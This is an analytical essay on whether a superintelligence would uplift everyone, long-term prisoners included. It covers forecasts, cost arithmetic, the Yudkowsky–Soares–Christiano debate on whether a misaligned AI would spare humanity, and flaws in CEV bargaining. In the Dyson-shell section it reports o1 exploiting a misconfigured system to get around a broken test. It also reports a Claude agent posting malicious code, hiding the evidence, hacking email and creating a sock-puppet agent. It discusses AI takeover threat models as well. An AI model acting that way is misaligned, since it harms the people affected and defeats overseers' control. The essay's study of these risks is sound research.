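# Whether a superintelligence would benefit everyone, including prisoners, or leave some people behind

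## The question, and why prisoners are the hard case

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field. Nobody has built one. Many people who work on AI expect very fast change once AI systems can improve themselves and do most research, a period usually called the singularity.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. The gains they describe include medicine that greatly lengthens healthy life and enough material abundance "to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy". Uplift means giving a person the main benefits of this kind: health, long life, material plenty and, for those who want it, greater mental ability. A person is left behind if others receive these benefits and they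 do not, whether somebody intended it, a rule caused it or nobody thought about it.

Even if a superintelligence produced enough to give everyone a rich life, a man serving life in a Louisiana prison, for example, might not receive a share.

The question is also no longer remote. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

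These forecasts are very uncertain. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave a probability of under 4 per cent that AI would speed up progress by November as much as it now seems to have. The new forecast relies heavily on one outside estimate of how fast progress has become at a single company, Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they published in a hurry and may have made errors. For long-term prisoners, meaning people serving life or a sentence of decades, the exact date matters less than it does for most of the debate. Someone who began a 50-year sentence in 2024 is due out in 2074, so even if the forecasts are forty years too early, that person, if still alive, would be in prison when the predicted change came.

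### Something, enough, or an equal share

A promise to "benefit everyone" can mean at least three different things. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, describes a new body whose questions range from safety to giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth, but a stake can be any size.

The weakest claim is that everyone gets something. It holds even for a prisoner whose only gain from the singularity is a cheaper phone call home. A stronger claim is that everyone gets enough, meaning that nobody falls below some level, such as decent food and housing and treatment for any disease that medicine can cure. The third claim is that everyone gets an equal share.

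Let *b* be the gain to one person and *t* the level that counts as enough. "Something" means that *b* is above zero for every person, "enough" means that *b* is at least *t* for every person, and "equal" means that *b* is the same for every person, whatever its size. Equal shares can therefore be too small for anyone to have enough, and everyone can have enough while a few people own galaxies. Theories of fair distribution disagree about which of these three outcomes people are entitled to, but uplift, as defined above, requires enough. A prisoner whose phone calls get cheaper but who then dies of a curable cancer has not been uplifted.

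Any definition of "enough" also has to include when people receive it. The Sentencing Project, an American research and advocacy group, runs a periodic census of people serving life in the United States. *A Matter of Life* (Nellis and Barry, 2025), the latest edition, found that nearly two-fifths of them were 55 or over. If a treatment for ageing reached prisons fifteen years after it reached everyone else, it would come too late for many of these older prisoners, even though an official could then truthfully say that everyone had access.

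### How a person could be left behind

The most discussed possibility is that a superintelligence would not care about people. It would pursue its own goals, to which people would be either an obstacle or irrelevant, and nobody inside or outside prison would benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this risk, AI takeover, as one challenge among many. Prisoners would not be left behind in that case, because nobody else would benefit either. A harder case is an AI that cares about some people more than others.

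Alternatively, the AI does exactly what its controllers ask, but they do not share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk, and they reject the view that the outcome depends entirely on alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They are right to separate this risk from misalignment, because an obedient AI does nothing for prisoners if the people it obeys see no reason to help them. Its obedience also removes one of the few possible checks on those people.

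A rule or an institution can also shut people out even when everyone at the top means well. This kind of failure has the most evidence behind it, though it sounds the mildest. Penal Reform International's *Global Prison Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by an organisation that campaigns for fairer criminal justice, has several examples. Around 831 million people lived in places affected by armed conflict in 2025, and humanitarian responses still largely overlooked the prisons there. A Colombian law of 2023 was supposed to offer some women alternatives to prison, but many of them did not know whether they were eligible or how to prove that they were the head of a household, as the law required, and they had no clear guidance on applying.

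Each kind of failure needs its own remedy. Better alignment research won't help a prisoner who can't fill in a required form, and even a generous payment scheme is useless if the AI's goals conflict with human interests.

### What prisoners lack

Long-term prisoners are the hard case because they usually lack money, a vote and public goodwill. Most people who are weak in one respect have some protection in another. A baby does no paid work and owns nothing, but almost everyone wants babies to do well. A poor pensioner has a vote, and an unpopular billionaire has money.

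Some prisoners have jobs, but Penal Reform International's *Global Prison Trends 2024* lists forced labour, unequal pay and others profiting from unpaid work among the problems of prison employment. Few people save much on those terms, and many had little money before prison. The organisation's 2026 survey cites a study from Malawi in which courts routinely jailed poor people for failing to pay fines they could not afford. If AI makes human labour cheap, prisoners will have hardly any labour to withhold and hardly any capital to live on instead.

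Some countries let prisoners vote and others do not, and the legal right is of little use if no ballot reaches the prison. Penal Reform International's *Global Prison Trends 2025* (2025) records both legal reforms and efforts to remove practical barriers during the 2024 elections. In the United States, though, every state except Maine and Vermont takes the vote away from people in prison for a serious crime, so politicians there can forget about these prisoners without losing their votes.

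Confinement itself also makes prisoners a hard case, though it tends to get less notice than it should. A free person turned away by one clinic can try another, borrow money, move abroad or protest. Everything a prisoner receives has to come through a single institution, and if that institution is short of money or slow, the prisoner can't go elsewhere. The staff may also lose heart. In a Taiwanese study that Penal Reform International describes, prison staff found it hard to offer meaningful education to people serving life, because those prisoners' exclusion from society seemed permanent.

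Public condemnation separates prisoners from other poor and powerless people. Pointing out that a group is excluded usually creates at least some pressure to include it, but when the group is people who have killed someone, part of the public will answer that their punishment is meant to exclude them. Theories of punishment differ on whether that answer is sound, but it has clearly shaped policy. Between 2020 and 2024 the number of people in American state and federal prisons fell by 13 per cent, while the number serving life fell by only 4 per cent. Nellis and Barry attribute the gap largely to reforms that passed over people convicted of violence, who make up most of those serving life. The number serving life without parole rose. The people with the longest sentences therefore benefited least as the system became more lenient. This is a small precedent from one country, but it is close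 to the pattern this report asks about, in which a broad benefit leaves some people behind.

### How many people this is

About 11.7 million people were in prison on any given day in 2023, according to an estimate in *Prison Matters 2025* (2025) by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The other standard count comes from the World Prison Brief, a database at Birkbeck, University of London. Its latest *World Prison Population List*, by Fair and Walmsley, covers 223 prison systems with data up to April 2024. The published numbers add up to 10.99 million, according to Birkbeck's *Prison populations continue to rise in many parts of the world*, and the total is probably above 11.5 million with estimates for detention centres in China and prison camps in North Korea.

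No published total includes the half a million people in that gap. Any scheme that worked from official lists would miss them, even if nobody decided to leave them out.

Many of the 11.7 million are not long-term prisoners. About a third are awaiting trial and are legally presumed innocent. Nobody knows how many people are serving life sentences worldwide. The last estimate, from 2014 data, was around half a million, and some countries, including China, appear to forbid publication of the figures. Where figures exist, they have mostly risen. In India, for example, the number of people serving life rose from 31,632 in 2000 to 75,040 in 2023.

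The United States has the best count. In 2024 it held 194,803 people serving life, one in six of its prisoners. Of these, 97,160 could one day get parole and 56,245 could not. The other 41,398 were serving what the Sentencing Project calls virtual life, a term of 50 years or more. Nellis and Barry estimate that the country holds 40 per cent of the world's people serving life. That is probably too high, because the American count includes virtual life sentences, while the older world estimate of half a million covers only formal ones. Without virtual life sentences, the American figure is 153,405, or about 31 per cent of the world estimate.

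### What it would cost to include them

The world had about 8.1 billion people in 2023, so 11.7 million prisoners make up 0.144 per cent of humanity, or roughly one person in 690.

If all 8,088 million people outside prison had already received uplift, extending it to the 11.7 million prisoners at the same cost per head would raise the total cost by 0.145 per cent. If the total were instead fixed and split equally, someone who would have had goods worth $100,000 a year with prisoners excluded would have about $99,856 with them included.

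Prisoners might well cost more per head than other people, because they need guards and escorts and many are ill. Penal Reform International puts tuberculosis rates in Latin American prisons at 50 to 100 times those of the general population. But each prisoner would have to cost about seven times as much as anyone else before including them raised the worldwide total by 1 per cent. At equal cost per head, including prisoners would add about half of one per cent in the United States, which has nearly 1.8 million people in prisons and jails out of some 340 million. It would add about 2 per cent in El Salvador, where a policy of mass imprisonment has put almost 2 per cent of the population behind bars, and that is still small compared with a century of progress in a few years.

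If everybody except prisoners had uplift, this arithmetic would rule out cost as the reason, but it doesn't show that the world can afford uplift for everyone. Any group of 11.7 million people is just as cheap to add once the rest are included, and about 690 such groups make up humanity. For prisoners alone to be left out, somebody would have had to decide on it or fail to notice. It would be easy to miss, because if every prisoner on Earth gained nothing, the average gain per person would drop by 0.14 per cent, too little to spot in a growth figure.

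### What has to go right

A long-term prisoner gets uplift only if a whole run of conditions holds, and good odds on each do not add up to good odds overall. With eight conditions, each 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all of them hold is 43 per cent. Real conditions are not independent, since a society that is decent to prisoners in one way will tend to be decent in others, so the figure is only an illustration. In order, from the machine to the cell door, they are these:

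1. An AI with goals of its own leaves people alive, with room to live well.
2. If the AI's task is to do what humanity wants, "humanity" includes people in prison.
3. The values that the AI picks up in training do not rank a prisoner's life below other lives.
4. The governments and firms that control the AI go on providing for people whose work they no longer need.
5. Enough people with influence accept that everyone has a claim to a share, including those who have done serious wrong.
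6. The rules for paying out that share do not strike prisoners off the list, and the payment reaches them.
7. Prison medical services deliver the new treatments, and do it while the patients are still alive.
8. The sentence leaves the prisoner a life in which the benefits are worth having.

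## Whether an AI with its own goals would spare anyone

Suppose a company trains a superintelligence that ends up with goals nobody chose, and nobody can control it or switch it off. Researchers who agree that this would be a disaster have argued for years about whether the AI would also kill everyone, and much of the argument is about very small numbers.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some enthusiasts for fast AI development say the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth and would leave it alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He argues that an AI that wanted as much energy as possible would surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson shell. Life on Earth would then lose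 its sunlight unless the AI left a gap in the shell.

An AI collecting the Sun's energy would need to leave only a tiny gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Earth has a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres (*d*) from the Sun, so it intercepts *R*²/4*d*² of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of that fortune is about $77, which Arnault doesn't send to a stranger who asks, even though he wouldn't notice losing it.

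Arnault is rich enough to pay, but he will pay only if he wants to. Similarly, sparing Earth would take little of the solar system's resources, but that doesn't give an AI a reason to do it. Yudkowsky says the comparison proves only this narrow point and has nothing to do with whether Arnault is generous. Even if Arnault gave everything away in random payments of $77, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible things to spend $77 on.

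If the AI did care about people, it could meet their bodies' energy needs with a tiny share of the Sun's output. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly two parts in a thousand trillion of what the Sun produces, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is less than a twentieth of a cent.

The argument works only if the AI keeps seeking more energy. Many people stop working once they have enough, and an AI might do the same. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI went to live in the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that training an AI on increasingly hard problems also trains it to be persistent. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start because of a fault in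 the test. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer.

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a more alarming case from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Anthropic's Claude. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task, then hid the evidence from the code's maintainer. It also hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent, posing as an ordinary user, to argue that its request was reasonable.

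These cases are good evidence that trained AI systems will push past obstacles, including people. They are weaker evidence about how much energy a superintelligence would want, because each task could be finished. Yudkowsky argues that an AI trained by present methods would probably have a jumble of goals, and that if even one were open-ended, the AI could always do slightly better with slightly more energy.

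### Trade and caution

Perhaps people could trade with the AI for sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country gets the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

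But this calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist, and it leaves out the option of taking Sylvania's land. Horses lost their jobs when cars arrived because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. If a superintelligence can make more of what it values from Earth's sunlight than people can, it gains more by taking the sunlight than by trading for what people make with it. Yudkowsky therefore seems to be right about ordinary trade.

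Two stranger kinds of trade might lead an AI to spare people, but neither is much to rely on. A distant alien civilisation might pay for living humans, or an AI might treat its makers well because it expects other powerful minds to reason the same way. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but says one version of the second idea has always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him.

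Soares also argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI could have a reason to kill people even if it didn't need their resources. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. Killing everyone might be easier than watching them indefinitely.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, replied in the discussion below that essay. He accepts that a fairly weak AI, in the middle of a fight for control, might have no safer way to deal with human opposition than killing people. But he thinks the danger to a very powerful AI would be negligible. Even a moderately advanced civilisation, he says, could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity far below one in a billion.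 Another participant reckoned that such an AI could also spare the resources for several superintelligent AI guards per human, which would keep everybody alive but under closer guard than any prisoner is now.

### What very slight concern could buy

Christiano mainly objected that Soares treats the AI as wholly indifferent to humans. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, and thought MIRI's rhetoric implied something like 99. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. Building industry as fast as possible would ruin the climate long before any Dyson shell was finished, and keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI by something like a month.

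When sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference about whether they live or die would outweigh the resources saved. A trillionth of humanity's budget is about $100 a year, and Christiano observes that people would spend far more than that on goals such as preserving the environment and treating fictional characters well.

Suppose an AI would give up a share *c* of its resources by sparing people, and that it values their living well at a fraction *w* of the value it places on everything else it could do with all its resources. If each extra unit of resources is worth as much to the AI as the last, it spares people when *w* is greater than *c*. Yudkowsky's argument covers the case where *w* is zero, in which the AI wouldn't give up even a tiny share of its resources to spare people. Christiano thinks that *w* could easily be more than a billionth.

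A billionth of everything a superintelligence could ever reach might be a whole galaxy. To give that up for humanity, an AI that had a use for every galaxy would have to value humanity more than a galaxy, and a mild preference for people being alive might not be enough. A weaker preference could suffice if each extra galaxy mattered less to the AI as it collected more.

In the discussion of Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Christiano's reason for expecting *w* to be above zero is that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, care a little about creatures too weak to demand it, such as cows. As Soares paraphrases the argument, this one case might justify a starting estimate of around 50 per cent. The possibility that human history was unusual could lower that to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent.

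MIRI answers that kindness came from a very peculiar human history, in which people needed to trade favours and used empathy to predict one another. In *Niceness is unnatural*, an earlier essay, Soares argues that real concern for others also benefits the person who feels it, because people are good at spotting those who fake it. A superintelligence would have little need of anybody's good opinion. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if kindness in humans had many separate causes, it is probably easy to produce, and that AI systems have causes of their own, such as being trained to imitate and please people. A single case can't support a confident estimate in either direction, so 50 per cent is a poorly supported starting point. But Christiano does show that near-certainty is unjustified, which is all his argument requires.

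### Concern that people would not welcome

Soares concedes that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doubts that this would do humans much good. He says he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into wiser creatures who understood friendship. An AI that set aside a few resources for humans could likewise use them on improved humans rather than on satisfying the preferences of humans as they are.

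An AI could also ruin people by granting their wishes, if it gave them power before they had the wisdom to use it. Soares points out that many teenagers hold foolish philosophies and, given the power, might commit themselves to one for ever.

Christiano finds this a strange picture of kindness. He argues that someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will normally try something else, and that an AI could notice people would rather not die without having a perfect theory of what they want. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, raised a further doubt. He expects an AI's idea of kindness to change as it thinks harder about what it values, until it favours some idealised human over the humans who actually exist. Another commenter replied that an AI with any kindness in it would avoid changes it could foresee ending horribly. Habryka answered that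 the AI might see nothing wrong with a change that we would find horrible.

The exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing people alive but warp them in some way it preferred, rather than kill them.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right about an uncontrolled AI only if it seeks resources without limit and its concern for living people is absent, badly misdirected or too weak to outweigh the resources that sparing them would take. People would live well under an uncontrolled AI only if it cared enough about those already alive to give up the resources they need, took some notice of what they want, and won control without a war that killed most of them. Christiano doesn't claim that all of this is likely. He has said that a 10 per cent risk of billions of deaths would be unacceptable, just as a 90 per cent risk would.

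### What they have said since

Soares and Yudkowsky still hold their conclusion. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the hopes that people would be useful trading partners or that an AI would leave them alone in a big universe. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, calls such ideas "hopes and copes". In October 2025, Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it with anything like modern methods.

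Others take a middle position. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of people but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. He adds that people should act much the same whether they expect 25 per cent of people to die or 90. That is fair advice for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover, but the difference matters a lot to the question of who would be left behind, because the answer depends on which people survive.

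Christiano has become much more worried about how soon a takeover could come. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he said the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

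His view of what would follow a takeover seems to have changed less. He told the Toronto audience that many people were "reasonably likely" to die during the takeover or shortly afterwards, and that human self-determination would end even if they lived. In 2023 he estimated that about half of takeovers would kill billions. Combined with the coin-flip odds of a takeover, that gives roughly a one in four chance of a takeover that kills billions, though both guesses are rough and were made three years apart.

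### A prisoner under an uncontrolled AI

An AI with no concern for people would treat a prisoner and a president alike, but they would fare equally only if everybody died. In a partial catastrophe of the kind Greenblatt expects, prisoners would probably do worse than average even if the AI never singled them out, because they couldn't leave a city or look for food unless somebody came to work and unlocked their cells.

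If the AI cares slightly about humans, a prisoner's prospects are better than they might seem. Christiano's argument is about care for the weak, and everyone is weak compared with a superintelligence. Prisoners lack the money and votes that other people have, but the AI would not have to reckon with those people either. Excluding prisoners would also save almost nothing, since 11.7 million bodies at 100 watts each use about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly what one large nuclear reactor produces. A conviction is a human court's decision, made on behalf of a state that would no longer be in charge, so an AI with its own goals has no evident reason to adopt the law's distinction between the convicted and the free.

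An AI could let people survive without improving their lives. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one set of estimates counted people as spared even if the AI only let them live out a normal lifespan. The AI would have enough energy to do more, because the sunlight reaching Earth carries nearly 9,000 times as much energy as humanity now uses. But it would have to care about people's health and prospects as well as their survival.

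An AI might not treat prisoners like everyone else. For example, it might care about humanity without caring about each human. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. An AI with that attitude to people might be content to keep a small sample of them, and nobody knows how it would choose whom to keep.

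Prisoners could also be left out of bargains. An AI that was not yet strong enough to win outright might promise safety to people who could help it, such as generals, officials and engineers, but prisoners would have nothing to offer. However, an AI worried about rivals would have less reason to harm prisoners without computers, because they are among the people least able to build another AI.

The AI could also pick up some of the uglier human preferences. Another commenter in that discussion asked why, if a trillionth of the AI's motivation might be kindness to the weak, another trillionth couldn't be enjoyment of its enemies' suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. Prisoners would not necessarily be the AI's enemies, but if it had learned from human writing to want wrongdoers to suffer, it might target them because courts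 have already identified them as wrongdoers.

The failure that seems most likely to me requires no malice. Christiano expects kindness to involve respect for autonomy, and the easiest way for an AI to respect human autonomy is to leave human institutions, including prisons, alone. An AI that kept sunlight reaching Earth, gave its medicines to governments and otherwise stayed out of human affairs would leave prisoners with whatever their governments decided to pass on.

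## An AI told to do what all humans would want

If engineers learn to give a superintelligence any goal, they will still have to choose one. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed leaving the choice to humanity. The AI would work out what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and thought longer, and then do it. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, would count every living person, so a prisoner's wishes would weigh as much as those of the judge who sentenced him.

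CEV is a goal, and nobody knows how to build an AI that follows it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page written mainly by Yudkowsky, warns against trying it with a first superintelligence. In 2004, Yudkowsky thought that arguing about what CEV would decide was fun but useless, so he charged people on his mailing list $10 for 48 hours of it. He didn't charge for pointing out problems with CEV. Readers have since found several problems.

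### What the AI would extrapolate

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, since he would ask for box B if he knew the facts. To extrapolate people's volition, the AI would work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together", so that they could influence one another.

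The result becomes less reliable as the AI extrapolates further. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle", and uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would not understand his own extrapolated wish.

The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who share it, so a mild, muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably put a huge value on cheesecake,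 for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone destroying the cheesecake we have.

This rule could harm prisoners as well as help them. A fairly small number of firm objectors could stop the AI from torturing murderers, but could also stop it from curing them. If most people mildly favoured treating everyone for ageing, and a tenth of humanity firmly objected to treating murderers, the AI might leave murderers untreated.

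The objectors would find it harder to exclude prisoners if the AI worked through general rules. Yudkowsky imagines a small set of background rules that operate like laws of nature, and gives ageing and death as an example of a rule we live under now. If the AI abolished ageing for everybody, prisoners would benefit automatically, and anyone who wanted to leave them out would have to win an exception.

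Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is only a starting procedure. Yudkowsky says its purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". CEV could replace itself with a different AI, a constitution or a legislature, or shut itself down, if that matched humanity's extrapolated wishes. This gives people a way out if the programmers have made a mistake, but it also means that any protection in the first version could later be removed.

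Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that even his rules about coherence might not belong in the starting procedure. If people must compromise on everything, they must also compromise on how to stop compromising, so he wanted any side that won strongly enough to be able to rewrite the procedure outright. The rules that help minorities most might therefore not apply to the first and most important decision.

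### Why he would count everyone

Yudkowsky says the programmers of the first superintelligence would be "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else. He would listen to anyone's advice on what the AI should do, but only after deleting the adviser's own name from it. If somebody called Dennis thought it fair that he should own the world, he couldn't ask for it, and nobody else would have a reason to ask on his behalf.

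He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the starting point. A CEV of one nation or religion would give everyone else a good reason to seize or sabotage the project.

Yudkowsky's best argument for including everyone is a thought experiment about terrorists. Suppose al-Qaeda had programmers good enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They might ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He wouldn't follow the Qur'an if they told him to, so they would do better to tell him to include the whole world and to extrapolate people's wishes far enough for everybody to see the truth, which they expect to be Islam. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give the terrorists, and then follows it himself.

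This argument protects prisoners better than the rule about deleting names. That rule would allow the advice "Leave out convicted murderers", which names nobody, and Dennis's neighbours could all recommend it. But al-Qaeda's programmers are murderers under American law and would be unlikely to give an American that advice. The American wouldn't want them to leave out everyone their own courts had condemned. A rule against counting convicts would let any government remove a person from humanity's decision by convicting them.

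In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) doesn't specify whose wishes count, so the designers must choose this group, called the extrapolation base. Arbital proposes everybody now alive, including young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any frozen patients whom medicine could revive.

Including someone may not be enough to benefit them. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only what was in the baby's own mind might produce what Yudkowsky calls a super-infant rather than an adult. Someone with Alzheimer's disease might likewise not wish for what other people would call a rescue. This is one reason Yudkowsky rejects giving each person a separate AI that serves only that person's volition. A collective process would also count parents' hopes for their children.

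Babies would therefore be safe in CEV largely because of what other people want for them. Prisoners have clearer wishes than babies, but other people are more likely to want things that could harm them.

### What a majority could do

Yudkowsky asked what would happen under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) if only 20 per cent of people turned out to be nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings, or might vote to disenfranchise the 20 per cent, though they wouldn't vote for their own misery. He wrote that "this is a real possibility" under CEV as he understood it. Prisoners are a far smaller minority than 20 per cent, so they would be much easier to outvote.

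A reader, Christian Rovner, told Yudkowsky that this made him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure. He argued that an AI can learn that a right is inalienable only from people who think it is, and that if most of extrapolated humanity disagreed, the programmers would be imposing their own morality on the world by protecting the right anyway. He also thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

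He guessed that whatever replaced CEV would have a bill of rights anyway. Prisoners have reason to want a firmer assurance, because majorities that write bills of rights sometimes make exceptions for convicts. The amendment that abolished slavery in the United States, for example, allows it as a punishment for crime.

Instead of rights, Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge, a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The judge could stop the AI but not steer it, since steering would amount to taking over the world. If the answer was no, the programmers might try another definition of what humanity wants, but Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts before concluding they were incompetent.

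Yudkowsky worried about how well a judge could do this. He was sure that something in any good future would horrify people today. Most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been horrified by the interracial marriages of 2000, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to them.

A judge from our own time could make a similar mistake about prisoners. He might approve a future in which eight billion people flourished and 11.7 million stayed in cells, because it would look fairly normal. A kinder future in which murderers went free and lived for centuries would shock him much more, and he might veto it. The Last Judge is good protection against a hell for everybody, but he could easily miss the neglect of prisoners.

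Arbital describes a more elaborate check, in which the AI would first extrapolate what everyone would want, then separately extrapolate what the project's contributors would want. The extrapolated contributors could only approve or reject the first result. If they rejected it, the AI would start again without any extrapolated person, or part of one, that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors would then judge the new result, and a second rejection would shut the process down.

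That filter would presumably remove some prisoners. It would also remove some people who have never broken a law, because it depends on what a person would do with power after extrapolation, not on criminal convictions. It would keep a man who killed at nineteen and has regretted it ever since.

### How one per cent could take almost everything

Arbital's main defence against a bullying majority is a kind of parliament, which Bostrom first suggested for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Every person gets a delegate, and the delegates bargain over what the AI should do. Someone who cares a lot about one decision can use most of their influence on it. Yudkowsky expected this to protect animals, for example, because few people would gain much from hurting them and a small group would care strongly about stopping it.

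Bargainers need some idea of what happens if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's parliament, delegates negotiate as though a lottery would then make one of them dictator, with an equal chance for each. No lottery takes place, but assuming one gives a small group some leverage, because even 1 per cent of the delegates would have a 1 per cent chance of getting everything they wanted.

Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, found that this leverage helps the cruellest people most. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes a few fanatics who sincerely think that all heretics deserve the worst punishment an AI can devise. The heretics' delegates have to treat that punishment as a real risk. To avoid it, they would vote for a lesser punishment, which could still be appalling.

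Yudkowsky put numbers on the problem in 2023. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, that this would be worth −100 to the other 99 per cent, and that the outcome the 99 per cent want would be worth +1 to them. An empty universe is worth 0. For the majority, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

The majority would rather have nothing than face the lottery, so the 1 per cent can demand that the AI use all of the universe's resources their way in return for not creating hell. The majority does slightly better by agreeing.

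More generally, if a share *p* of people want a hell that is *h* times as bad as the good outcome is good, the lottery is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph* to everyone else. This is zero when *p* is 1/(1 + *h*), which is 1 in 101 when *h* is 100. If *h* were 100 and only 0.1 per cent of people were fanatics, the lottery would be worth 0.899, and the majority could keep most of the future. If *h* were 1,000, the same 0.1 per cent could take nearly everything.

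Yudkowsky agreed that this flaw, which could have led to an outcome worse than extinction, was more than enough reason to abandon the lottery as a starting point for negotiation. He added that anyone who could miss it, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to implement CEV. Cederborg says that nobody noticed it for over a decade. That is true counting from Bostrom's original suggestion in 2009, but the version for CEV dates from 2016.

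One critic answered that the calculation depends on hell being almost unlimitedly bad. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, the lesser punishment may be so close to it that threatening something worse has little effect. Cederborg replied that a very capable AI could always think of something far worse than a punishment humans can understand. He also gave milder cases that don't need an extreme hell. For example, if Steve wants everyone else punished but will settle for extra wealth or a bigger say over distant galaxies, he gets more of these the more hateful he is.

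Dropping the lottery doesn't make prisoners safe, because the threat would then come from a vengeful majority of perhaps 51 per cent instead of from 1 per cent. Cederborg notes that without the lottery, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

The lottery could also be worse for prisoners than for other people. If the 1 per cent in Yudkowsky's example wanted a hell only for prisoners and would give everyone else the good outcome, the lottery would be worth 0.99 + 0.01 = 1 to someone outside prison, the same as if there were no fanatics. It would still be worth −0.01 to a prisoner. People outside prison would therefore lose nothing by accepting the lottery, unless they cared what happened to prisoners.

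Cederborg describes a very similar bargain. The fanatics spare the mild heretics, who are willing to convert, in exchange for their conversion and their votes. Together they agree on what to do to the severe heretics, who are unwilling to convert. In a real negotiation, people convicted of terrible crimes would be an obvious group to sacrifice in such a deal.

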